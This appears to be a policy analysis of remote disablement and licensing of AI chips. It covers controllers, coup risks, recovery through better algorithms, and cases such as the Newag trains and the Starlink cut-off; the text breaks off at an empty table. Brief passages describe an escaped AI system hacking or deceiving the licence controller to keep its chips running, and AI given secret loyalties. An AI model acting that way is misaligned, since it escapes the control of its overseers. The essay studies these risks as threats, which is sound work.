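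States could threaten one another in the same way. Aarne and Petrie discuss an arrangement in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI compute. They don't expect any bloc to do this regularly, but the threat is meant to let states that are behind in AI bargain for a slowdown or a share of the technology. This depends on the threat being mutual, because a state that could disable everyone else's chips while its own were safe could use the same threat to stay ahead.

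Re-licensing B's and C's chips to A would give A the most compute. If B and C rented their chips, the people on site would be less of an obstacle, because the cloud provider's staff already run the machines for whoever pays. If the provider cooperated, its staff could close B's account and assign the machines to A, perhaps within hours. A would have to run its own model on the chips unless someone also obtained B's weights.

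### Relative and absolute advantage

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. For the working compute of A, B and C, the index starts at 40² + 35² + 25² = 3,450. (The US merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.)

The table measures capacity in units of 1% of the original total:

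| What the controller does | Shares of working compute | Concentration index | A's capacity | Total working capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40%, 35%, 25% | 3,450 | 40 | 100 |
| Disables B's chips | 62%, 38% | 5,266 | 40 | 65 |
| Disables B's and C's chips | 100% | 10,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Gives B's chips to A | 75%, 25% | 6,250 | 75 | 100 |
| Gives B's and C's chips to A | 100% | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

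Disabling both rivals makes A a monopolist without adding to its capacity, whereas seizing their chips multiplies A's capacity by 2.5. The index is 10,000 in both cases, so it is a poor guide to what A can do. It also doesn't reflect threats, since it would still be 3,450 if the controller frightened all three developers into obedience.

A relative advantage is enough when rivals are the main obstacle. Without B and C, customers have no other supplier, so A can raise its prices and choose whom to serve, although it can't serve everyone. Similarly, if B and C use their models to find and fix the security flaws that A's model would exploit, stopping their chips makes A's cyberattacks more likely to succeed, even though A's model hasn't improved.

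A needs absolute capacity when the obstacle is the size of the job. If a training run would take A 100 days on its own chips, disabling B's and C's chips won't shorten it. Using those chips as well would cut the time to 40 days, assuming A could use them as effectively as its own. Likewise, replacing a large part of a civil service with AI would mean running a great many copies of a model at once, and disabling other people's chips doesn't help with that.

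Foreign rivals also make it less attractive to disable chips. Suppose the country has half of the world's AI compute. Disabling B and C would make A a monopolist at home, but it would reduce the country's share of the world's working compute from 50% to 29%. A government that cared about its position abroad would probably prefer to seize the chips or leave them alone.

### How long denial has to last

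Once B's chips are back on, B can start catching up, so denial leads to a lasting lead only if it continues long enough. If licences last *T* days and expire evenly, and the controller refuses to renew them for *t* days, with *t* greater than *T*, B loses

*t* − *T*/2

days of work. With 30-day licences, the controller would have to refuse for 135 days to set B back by 120 days, or about four months. With 12-hour licences, it would take only a few hours more than 120 days.

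At the recent pace of progress, a four-month setback probably wouldn't be permanent. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months, and it has since measured smaller gaps. Their developers kept competing despite being further behind than B would be. Forethought also mentions that laggards might catch up by training good models with relatively little compute or by stealing a leader's weights.

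A four-month lead could matter far more once AI can do all the work of AI research. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years of progress in the first four months after that point. A four-month lead might then resemble the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. This is one researcher's estimate of something that has never happened, so it deserves a lot of caution. If it is even roughly right, a controller could gain much more by refusing licences at the right moment than by refusing them for longer at another time.

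A controller might be able to keep refusing to renew licences for 135 days, since the court in California took six months to rule on the government's measures against Anthropic. But the export controls on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks. If the controller had refused to renew 30-day licences for 20 days, B would have lost about a week of work.

B might suffer lasting commercial damage much sooner. It would still have to pay its staff and debts while earning little or nothing, and customers and researchers who left for A might not come back. A well-funded developer could probably survive this longer than a small one, so denial may do the most lasting harm to rivals that were already weak.

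Other states would have time to respond to a denial that lasted for months. Aarne and Petrie consider whether a state could break an AI agreement and gain a decisive advantage before the others reacted. If the others could detect violations almost immediately, the state might have only hours, and in April 2025 Aarne and Petrie thought it implausible that a state could gain such an advantage that quickly.

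### What stops working at once

Stopping the chips that run finished models does damage much faster than stopping training. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so after an interruption they can continue from the last copy and lose little except time. A company whose customer-service or coding agents run in the cloud loses those agents as soon as the chips stop. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt day-to-day operations around the world and advises organizations to plan for one.

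Some uses of AI, such as drafting a report or analyzing last month's sales, can wait until the chips are running again, but others are valuable only if they work continuously. If a bank relies on a cloud model to detect fraud, or an army relies on one to interpret sensor data, an outage of a few hours could do irreversible harm. Network security may be the most exposed, because an attacker could time the outage to coincide with an attack.

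Models on phones and laptops would keep working, since Aarne and Petrie, at least, want to restrict only specialized AI chips. A drone that carried its own unlicensed chip would too. Anything a model had already produced, such as a program or a drug design, would remain usable.

Long licences would give a developer time to protect its most urgent work. Suppose B uses 40% of its chips to serve customers and can move work freely between chips. If it stops training first, it can keep serving all its customers for 18 days with 30-day licences, but for only about seven hours with 12-hour licences.

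A controller who wants a lasting lead in AI has to keep rivals' chips off for months, while one who wants to disable an opponent's defenses during an attack may need only a few hours. A short shutdown is much easier to get away with, because the controller can blame a technical fault and restore the licences before anyone has finished investigating.

### Who the controller might be

Proposals for kill switches often leave it unclear who would pull the trigger, as *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) complains. Feldgoise and colleagues note that the party able to carry out a shutdown may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The possible controllers differ in how much they could gain and in how long they could probably keep it up:

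| Controller | What the controller needs | What the controller could gain | How long it might last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head of government | Officials who obey, and police or soldiers for a seizure | Control over which developers operate, or the use of their chips | Months or longer |
| Agency | The signing key and a plausible reason | Influence over developers, and favors from those it spares | Months, unless a court or minister intervenes |
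| Chipmaker | The key that signs its firmware | Better terms from customers, or an advantage for its own models | Until governments intervene or customers switch |
| Foreign state | Legal power over the chipmaker or licensing agency | Concessions from countries that import the chips | Until those countries have other chips |
| Insider | Access to the systems that sign or deliver licences | Bribes, revenge or a brief advantage for one firm | Hours or days |
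| Key thief | A copy of the signing key | Chips that run without permission | Until the controller can replace the key |
| AI system | The ability to hack or deceive the controller | Compute that nobody can switch off remotely | Until someone cuts the power |

An agency could benefit from this power without running any AI itself. Developers that needed a new licence from it every month would have good reason to hire its former officials and avoid criticizing it in public, even if it never refused anyone.

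Chipmakers have the technical means to disable chips, but usually little motive to do so. Nvidia makes money by selling chips to competing developers, so disabling one developer's chips would lose it a customer and frighten the rest. A company like Google has a greater conflict of interest, because it rents the chips it designs to developers it competes with. Forethought recommends discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips, as one way to spread decisions among more companies.

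A foreign state's motive for controlling chips is leverage. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman argues that tracking chips and disabling them remotely would amount to an "enormous transfer of power to one actor: America". He bases this on weaponized interdependence, a theory by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in which states that control the hubs of an economic network use them to coerce others. In August 2020, the United States barred foreign companies from supplying the Chinese firm Huawei with chips made using American technology. Suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea risked losing access to American software and equipment if they continued, and Huawei's chip supply suffered badly. The ban affected only future deliveries, but remote disablement could also stop chips Huawei already had. Kellerman expects this leverage to disappear if China develops good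 alternatives to Nvidia's chips.

An insider at the agency or the chipmaker could do less, because colleagues would investigate as soon as an owner complained. But a few hours might be enough if the insider was working with someone who planned to attack the owner's network.

An attacker would probably have to break into the controller's systems to steal the signing key, and AI is getting good at this kind of attack. For the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers built a simulated corporate network that had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into it in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). However, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according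 to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026). A careful controller would keep the signing key on a device with no network connection. The servers that deliver licences are harder to isolate, so an attacker might find it easier to interrupt deliveries than to copy the key.

A stolen licence key can only keep chips running, but an AI system that had escaped its developer's control could use one to sign licences for the chips it was running on. If the matching public key was fixed in the chips' circuits, it could not be replaced, so someone would have to find the chips and cut their power to stop the system.

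### Chips and coups

A head of government could probably gain the most, because only a government can readily combine licences with force. Forethought's argument about coups starts from the observation that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse to cooperate, which limits what any leader can do. AI that surpassed top human experts in fields such as weapons development, planning and hacking could weaken this limit in three ways:

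- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that were openly loyal to them.
- Someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties and sell them to the government or the army.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI.

Control of chips matters most as a way to gain exclusive access to capable AI. If several developers have similarly capable AI, they can check one another. Forethought argues that a country with a single leading project would be in more danger, because nobody outside the project would have the expertise to examine its models for secret loyalties, and the government and army would depend on it for all their AI. A head of government allied with one developer could create both conditions by disabling the other developers' chips, even if the allied developer gained none.

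Denying others AI could also help plotters during the coup itself. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening. If those other forces relied on AI in licensed data centers, the plotters might paralyze them for a day by withholding licences. Aarne and Petrie remark that whoever controls the AI systems of a largely AI-based military would in effect control the country. Licences alone wouldn't give a plotter that much control, because withholding them could stop the army's AI from working but couldn't make it follow the plotter's orders.

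The plotters might need far more compute to govern afterwards, because AI would have to replace officials and soldiers who refused to work for them. That would give them a reason to seize chips as well as disable them. Forethought imagines a scenario in which a US project in 2030 brings frontier AI development and compute under one authority, and the head of that authority secretly makes the resulting military AI loyal to himself. With licensing, the government could set up such a project more quickly, because it could stop the chips of any developer that refused to join.

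But a secret plot that began by disabling B and C would attract attention before A had time to get far enough ahead. The owners, customers and investors of B and C would all want to know why the chips had stopped. A patient plotter might do better to use threats and neutral-looking rules, which are less noticeable.

The head of government would also need someone to sign or withhold the licences. Forethought's main worry is that AI will eventually replace the officials who might refuse an unlawful order. Until then, the staff who hold the signing key could refuse, though one compliant official might be enough if only one signature is required.

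## What the tools add to existing powers, and what weakens them

An official who can't get anyone to withhold a licence still has older ways to stop a developer. A government can send police to a data center, have the local utility cut its power, or order the owner to shut it down. If the developer rents its compute, the cloud provider can close its account. Hardware tools change the balance of power only if they can do something these methods can't, or do the same things more easily.

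Suppose B, the target, rents some chips from a domestic cloud provider, runs others in its own data center at home, and runs the rest in a data center in a foreign country that won't help.

Police could occupy both domestic sites within a day or so. They could also take the chips away, which isn't possible by withholding a licence. Cutting the power would need fewer people, but backup generators might keep the machines running for a while, and the provider's other customers would lose service too. The provider could close B's account without affecting anyone else. Ansari notes that providers routinely suspend accounts, but that this doesn't work on machines customers run themselves. An order to B would cover all three sites if B's managers obeyed it. If B's chips needed operating licences, a controller could stop all of them without help from B, the provider or the foreign government.

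| Method | Reach | Time to take effect | Who must cooperate | Precision | Secrecy | Undoing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police raid | The state's own territory | Hours to days | Many officers at every site | A building, or single racks with the staff's help | Very low | Easy, unless police remove or damage equipment |
| Power cut | The state's own territory | Minutes to days, depending on generators | A few utility workers per site | A whole site | Low, though it might pass for a fault | Hours |
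| Order to the owner | Anywhere the owner's staff obey | Hours, if the owner complies | The owner | As precise as the order | Possible if the owner keeps quiet | Hours |
| Closing a cloud account | The provider's sites worldwide | Minutes | A few of the provider's staff | One customer | Low, because the customer notices at once | Minutes, if the provider kept the data |
| Withholding licences | Licensed chips anywhere | Half the chips after half a licence term | Whoever signs, possibly one person | A single chip | Fairly high, because it might pass for a fault | As soon as new licences arrive |

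### Where licences add most, and least

Licences add most to a government's existing powers when the chips are abroad. Castro, in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, gives the example of an Indian company that buys 10,000 GPUs from Nvidia and later resells them to a Chinese firm. American police can't raid a data center in China, but if the chips needed licences, Nvidia or the US government could refuse to renew them. Otherwise the government could stop the chips only by sabotage or military force, either of which might start a war. Nuclear inspectors have no comparable power, since the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Ansari points out, works with the consent of member states and can't remotely disable a reactor.

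Domestically, the tools mainly change how many people can refuse. If B had ten data centers and each raid took 50 officers, 500 people would have to cooperate, and any of them might warn B or talk to a journalist. Closing an account takes only a few people, but they work for a company that can refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, whereas a licence expires whether or not the company agrees.

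Withholding licences is also easy to undo, which could make it more tempting. A government that would not bomb a data center over a trade dispute might well let some licences lapse for a week.

Licences add much less against a developer that rents its compute from a domestic provider, which the government can already pressure. They add even less to seizure, which still needs people on site.

Licences wouldn't necessarily stop chips faster than police could, either. With 30-day licences, half of B's chips would still be running after two weeks. If police could close every site in a day, licences would have to last less than two days to stop half the chips sooner.

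A compute registry would help with the older methods as well, since it would give the police addresses.

### Chips that the controls don't reach

None of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents in the world today needs a licence to run. A firmware update might add a licence check to some of them, but owners who worry about a shutdown would be less willing to install it. Otherwise, licensing depends on new chips replacing old ones, which would take roughly four to eight years according to the estimates given earlier.

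Suppose every new chip needed a licence from tomorrow, the world's total compute doubled each year, and nobody scrapped old chips. The unlicensed share of compute would fall to half after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. A controller could then stop seven-eighths of the world's compute, but the original 20 million unlicensed chips would still be running.

Training a good model takes a very small part of that. At the speed assumed earlier, 20,000 H100s, or 0.1% of today's stock, need about 195 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The strongest models may be among the exceptions, and a developer also needs compute for experiments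 and for serving customers. Even so, someone with a modest stock of old chips could train a capable model after every licensed chip had stopped.

Governments could still use police or power cuts to stop old chips in their own countries. The hardest to stop would be old chips smuggled to a country beyond the controller's reach, since neither the police nor a licensing agency could do much about them.

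Developers may also be able to spread training over several sites. Training usually takes place in one big cluster because standard methods need very fast links between chips, but newer methods let distant groups of chips work separately and exchange results occasionally. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such run, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can work as well for frontier models, which are much larger.

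If operators can spread their chips across many small sites, this would weaken physical powers more than licences. Police would have to find and raid many sites instead of one, and each might be too small to appear in the registry. But every licensed chip needs its own licence wherever it is, so spreading 20,000 of them over 50 buildings wouldn't protect any of them. Spreading chips out would only help if they were unlicensed, or if the rule applied to large clusters and not to individual chips.

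### How quickly better algorithms make up for lost compute

A developer that has lost most of its chips can still benefit from better training methods. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. If a developer keeps a share *s* of its compute and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, it regains its former training capability after

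12 × ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*) months

For a developer cut to a tenth of its compute, with a sixfold yearly gain, this comes to about 15 months.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues combined the results of many benchmarks into one capability score for each model. They then compared Meta's LLaMA models of different sizes, which shared the same methods and data within each generation, to see how much the score rose with compute alone. They attributed the rest of the frontier's improvement to better algorithms. But they had enough data for only three generations of LLaMA, and the range of estimates runs from no gain at all to fiftyfold a year. The table shows the months needed at the central estimate and at the estimates from two of the generations:

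| Compute left | Fourfold yearly gain (LLaMA 2) | Sixfold (central estimate) | Twentyfold (LLaMA 3.1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A half | 6 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| A tenth | 20 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| A hundredth | 40 months | 31 months | 18 months |

(Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 estimate than of the others.)

After regaining its former capability, the developer would still be behind its rivals, who would have had the same 15 months to improve with all their chips. Ho and colleagues find that the frontier's score rises each year by about as much as it did between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so the developer would be behind by about one and a quarter times that gap. It would also have far fewer chips for serving customers, although more efficient models might take less compute to run.

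The calculation assumes that the developer can use every new method as soon as anyone discovers it, but the leading companies keep many of their methods secret. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

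Some methods also help less when a developer has less compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. A developer cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations might lose little of the benefit, while one cut to a thousandth of its compute could lose much more.

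A developer that had to discover the new methods itself would be in a worse position, because research takes compute too. Kaplan wrote that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

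If research compute falls to a tenth and labor stays the same, progress slows to about 35% of its former rate. A developer whose own research had been improving its efficiency sixfold a year would then improve it only about 1.9-fold a year, and would need about 43 months instead of 15 to regain its former capability.

It might take longer still, because a developer that lost its chips would also lose the AI that now does much of its research labor. AP (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributes 80% of this acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for growth in research compute.

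Judging by these rough numbers, denial would probably do the most lasting damage to a developer that relies on its own secret methods. A developer that can copy published methods would recover sooner. One willing to download an open-weight model could be only months behind, if it has enough chips to run the model. According to Ansari, fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to new tasks, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

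Better algorithms also weaken rules that apply only above a certain amount of compute. If the sixfold estimate is right, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year, so a FlexHEG that blocked only runs above 10²⁶ would no longer stop it. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish says that since June the company has favored lowering the threshold for regulating large developers' models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Just 2,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in 195 days. As algorithms improved, a controller who restricted large training runs would need power over more and more small clusters.

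### Buyers who look elsewhere

The prospect of a foreign off-switch gives buyers a reason to choose other chips. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who said Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The Chip Security Act was only a bill at the time, so the proposal to track chips was enough to give Beijing a reason, or at least an excuse, to object.

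Nvidia has since lost much of the Chinese market. Huang says it had about 95% before US export controls shut it out, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Its share was 34% in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

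Huawei may be further ahead now. *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of the company's leaders, claims its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China. His claim doesn't match IDC's figures for the first half of the year, though he may have been using a different period or measure. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers are expected to gain a good deal more of the market.

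It is hard to tell how much of this comes from fear of remote control. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) points to US export restrictions, Beijing's promotion of local chips, and the approval that Chinese companies need to import Nvidia's. The US restrictions would have cut Nvidia's sales even if nobody had proposed an off-switch, and Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2025. The H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, is the best evidence that restricted supply isn't the whole explanation. ChinaTechNews reports that by the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it in China, Beijing was already encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead. China seems likely to continue that policy with or without remote disablement, though remote disablement would probably strengthen it.

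The shipment figures also overstate how far China has replaced American chips, because they count chips rather than computing power. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Chinese suppliers had passed half of the market but that Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. Experts disagree about how soon that will change. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is "generations behind" in important areas and another that recent Chinese chips are approaching parity with Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation.

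Other buyers have fewer alternatives. Castro expects both American and foreign customers to worry about a unilateral shutdown, much as American officials worry about Chinese-made cars and port cranes. But Europe would struggle to replace American chips quickly. Kellerman reports that the EU's €43 billion Chips Act is meant to raise Europe's share of world chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030, but that the share is on course to reach only 11.7%.

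An American controller would therefore tend to lose power over China first and keep it longest over American and allied companies. If Chinese developers eventually moved entirely to Huawei's chips, a controller that refused to sign any licences would shut down AI companies in California but not those in Beijing.

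## Cases in which remote control of equipment or services was used

There is no public record of anyone remotely shutting down an AI chip against its owner's wishes. But companies and governments have cut people off from trains, harvesters, satellite internet, email and cloud storage. These cases show who has used such powers and whether the people affected could do anything about it.

### Machines that stopped in the wrong place

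In 2022, several Impuls trains belonging to Lower Silesian Railways, a Polish operator, wouldn't start after the operator sent them to an independent workshop, SPS, rather than to their manufacturer, Newag. The dispute that followed involved 11 trains, according to Railway Technology. Boing Boing (2023) reports that SPS's mechanics found nothing wrong with the trains, but that the operator had to change its timetables and run shorter, more crowded trains. SPS also faced a contractual penalty of several thousand zlotys a day, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish hackers. According to RAILTARGET, the group got the first train running just before the operator could have canceled SPS's contract.

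The hackers copied the software from the trains' controllers and studied it for months. 404 Media reports that they found code that stopped a train if its GPS tracker showed it had spent a certain number of days at an independent repair center. The code included the coordinates of Polish workshops that could service the trains. According to Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts*, a train could also lock if someone replaced certain parts with ones that lacked a serial number approved by Newag.

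Newag denies disabling the trains. It said a "safety system" had blocked them, but no such system appears in the 20,000 pages of production documents. It also wanted the repaired trains out of service because hackers might have made them unsafe, though it said in its copyright suit that the hackers installed no modified software. The evidence of a deliberate lock comes mainly from hackers whom SPS was paying, but it is specific. Newag's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the workshop coordinates in the code.

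SPS got the trains running without a court's help, and Newag then sued it. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that Newag sought €1.37 million from SPS and Dragon Sector for damage to its reputation. SPS was preparing a counterclaim for the time the trains had stood idle.

If the hackers are right, Newag used precise region locking to hurt particular competitors. The trains checked their own location and stopped, so nobody had to send a command.

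A remote lock can also stop thieves from using equipment they have seized. In 2022, Russian soldiers stole about $5 million worth of John Deere farm machinery from a showroom in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and took some of it to Chechnya. The machines were unusable there because someone had locked them remotely, according to Krytyka Polityczna's *At America's mercy. What if Trump ordered us to turn off Gmail?* (2026), which retells the story secondhand. According to news reports at the time, the machines' GPS had also shown where they were. The thieves could still have sold the machines for parts.

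A larger case followed in February 2026, when SpaceX cut off Russian troops in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, but Russian units had also obtained terminals unofficially and were increasingly using them to fly drones. The first countermeasure was a speed limit that disconnected terminals moving faster than 75–90 km/h, according to DroneXL (2026). This could cut off drones in flight, but it didn't affect stationary terminals, such as those in trenches.

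The second was a whitelist, a list of terminals that the Ukrainian government had approved. OSW (2026), a Warsaw think tank, reports that on February 5 SpaceX cut off the terminals that weren't registered in Ukraine. Ukraine could register its own terminals and let SpaceX disconnect the rest, so it didn't need to find the Russian ones. A controller who licenses chips could stop smuggled ones the same way.

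Russian communications at the front failed within hours of the Starlink cut-off, according to DroneXL. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said Russia attacked less in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Ukrainian officials had reason to exaggerate, but Russian military bloggers also complained about a "massive failure of terminals", according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*. Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometers in its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023, according to The Insider's *No connection*. It is hard to say how much the cut-off contributed to this.

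Some Ukrainians also lost service. The whitelist was updated only once a day at first, and the defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told people whose newly registered terminals weren't working yet to wait, according to UNN, a Ukrainian news agency.

SpaceX carried out the shutdown using the list that Ukraine supplied. According to The Washington Times (2026), Elon Musk, who runs the company, wrote that "the steps we took" seemed to have worked. By his own account, he had refused a Ukrainian request in 2022 to activate Starlink around Sevastopol, in Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. Later press reports say he also had existing coverage near Kherson switched off that autumn, but they rely on unnamed sources and SpaceX disputes them.

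### Services lost after sanctions

In July 2025, Microsoft, an American company, applied European Union sanctions by suspending its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The suspension came within ten days of the EU sanctioning Nayara on July 18. Nayara complained that it couldn't access its own data despite having "fully paid-up licences", according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). An Indian provider, Rediff, supplied basic email but couldn't recover the old messages and files, Outlook Business reports.

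Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, which formally notified Microsoft of the case on July 28. Microsoft restored the services by July 30, just before the hearing. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that Nayara withdrew its petition, but according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025), the company said the court had disposed of the petition in its favor. The court seems not to have ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services.

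The EU sanctions probably did not require Microsoft to suspend Nayara's services. Nayara called the suspension Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). Nayara was still under sanctions when Microsoft restored the services, so Microsoft had probably either been too cautious or found a lawful way to continue. Microsoft said only that it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU, according to IANS's *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025).

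Nayara also had to cut production at its 400,000-barrel-a-day refinery. But Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, so the sanctions themselves seem to have done more damage than the loss of software.

Microsoft's role is less clear in the case of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. On February 6, 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, who then lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Court staff said Microsoft had canceled the account, according to Africanews (2025). Microsoft replied that it had never suspended its services to the court, but confirmed that it had been in contact with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its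 sanctioned official" (Microsoft, 2025). The company wouldn't explain exactly how the disconnection happened, according to Techzine.

A year later, Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British members of parliament that it was the court that had decided to cut Khan off. One of them objected that Microsoft had had to follow the sanctions. Milward answered "We did", but added that the court could switch its own users on and off. (The exchange is in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).)

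Both versions could be partly true. Microsoft might have told the court that it couldn't legally provide services to Khan and left the court to close the account. If so, the United States cut off an official in The Hague without ordering a shutdown, and nobody has had to accept responsibility for it.

Banks in Britain also blocked Khan's accounts, six senior officials left the court because of worries about sanctions, and contractors and aid groups reduced their work for it. By September 2026, the United States had sanctioned 13 people at the court, including several judges, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026).

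The court had no quick remedy like Nayara's, so it made itself harder to cut off. Reuters' *ICC deputy prosecutor says court insulated against US sanctions, FT reports* (2026) describes how the court replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source alternative, and found other arrangements for banking and health insurance. It had also paid its staff months in advance. The court announced these measures more than 19 months after Trump sanctioned Khan.

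### A government's pause and a company's refusal

In March 2025, days after Presidents Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky quarreled in the White House, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American program. Maxar, an American company whose images Ukraine used to track Russian troops, confirmed that the government had made the decision. Ukraine had little hope of challenging the suspension in court, because the United States was providing the images as aid. The government restored access within about a week, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

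This is the clearest case here of a cut-off being used as leverage. We cannot know how much the images mattered, because the United States had also stopped sending weapons and sharing intelligence. But the case fits the earlier argument that a controller may gain more from a threat or a short interruption than from a prolonged one.

In 2025, Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defense ministry. The Guardian had reported on August 6 that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft opened a review nine days later, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had disabled the services. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, based the decision on Microsoft's terms of service, which prohibit using its technology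 for mass surveillance of civilians.

This case comes closest to denying someone compute for AI. The action was fairly precise, since Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions and said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Microsoft reviewed its own records, including financial statements and internal messages, without reading the unit's files. It found evidence that the unit used storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

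Outsiders can't judge whether the response was proportionate because Microsoft hasn't said exactly which services it suspended, as EFF, a digital rights group, complained in May 2026. Microsoft also didn't need anyone else's approval to act. Many people would support its reason, but it could have used the same terms of service and technical access for a worse one.

### Switches that nobody is known to have used

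In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The report relied on unnamed sources and both companies declined to comment, so the switch plausibly exists, but there is little public evidence for it. Like the lock on the stolen harvesters, it would stop whoever seized the equipment from using it. An invader who captured TSMC's factories couldn't use them to make the best AI chips.

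In 2025, European politicians worried that the United States could switch off their F-35s, American fighter jets that many allies fly. Kellerman says there is no kill switch, and quotes Farrell and Newman, whose sources told them the same. However, a former US defense official told Farrell and Newman that the software updates, maintenance and targeting data the jets rely on all flow "back through the United States", which could block them.

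An F-35 without this support could presumably still take off, but it would become less useful over time. ASML's machines also need frequent servicing, so they would probably stop working eventually if it ended, even without a shutdown switch. AI chips depend less on their manufacturer from day to day, but owners who stopped receiving Nvidia's software updates would miss security fixes and might be unable to run newer programs. A government could therefore put some pressure on foreign owners of AI chips even if the hardware had no licence checks.

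### Who decided, and who could reverse it

| Case | Who decided | Stated reason | Speed | Who else was hurt | Remedy and result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
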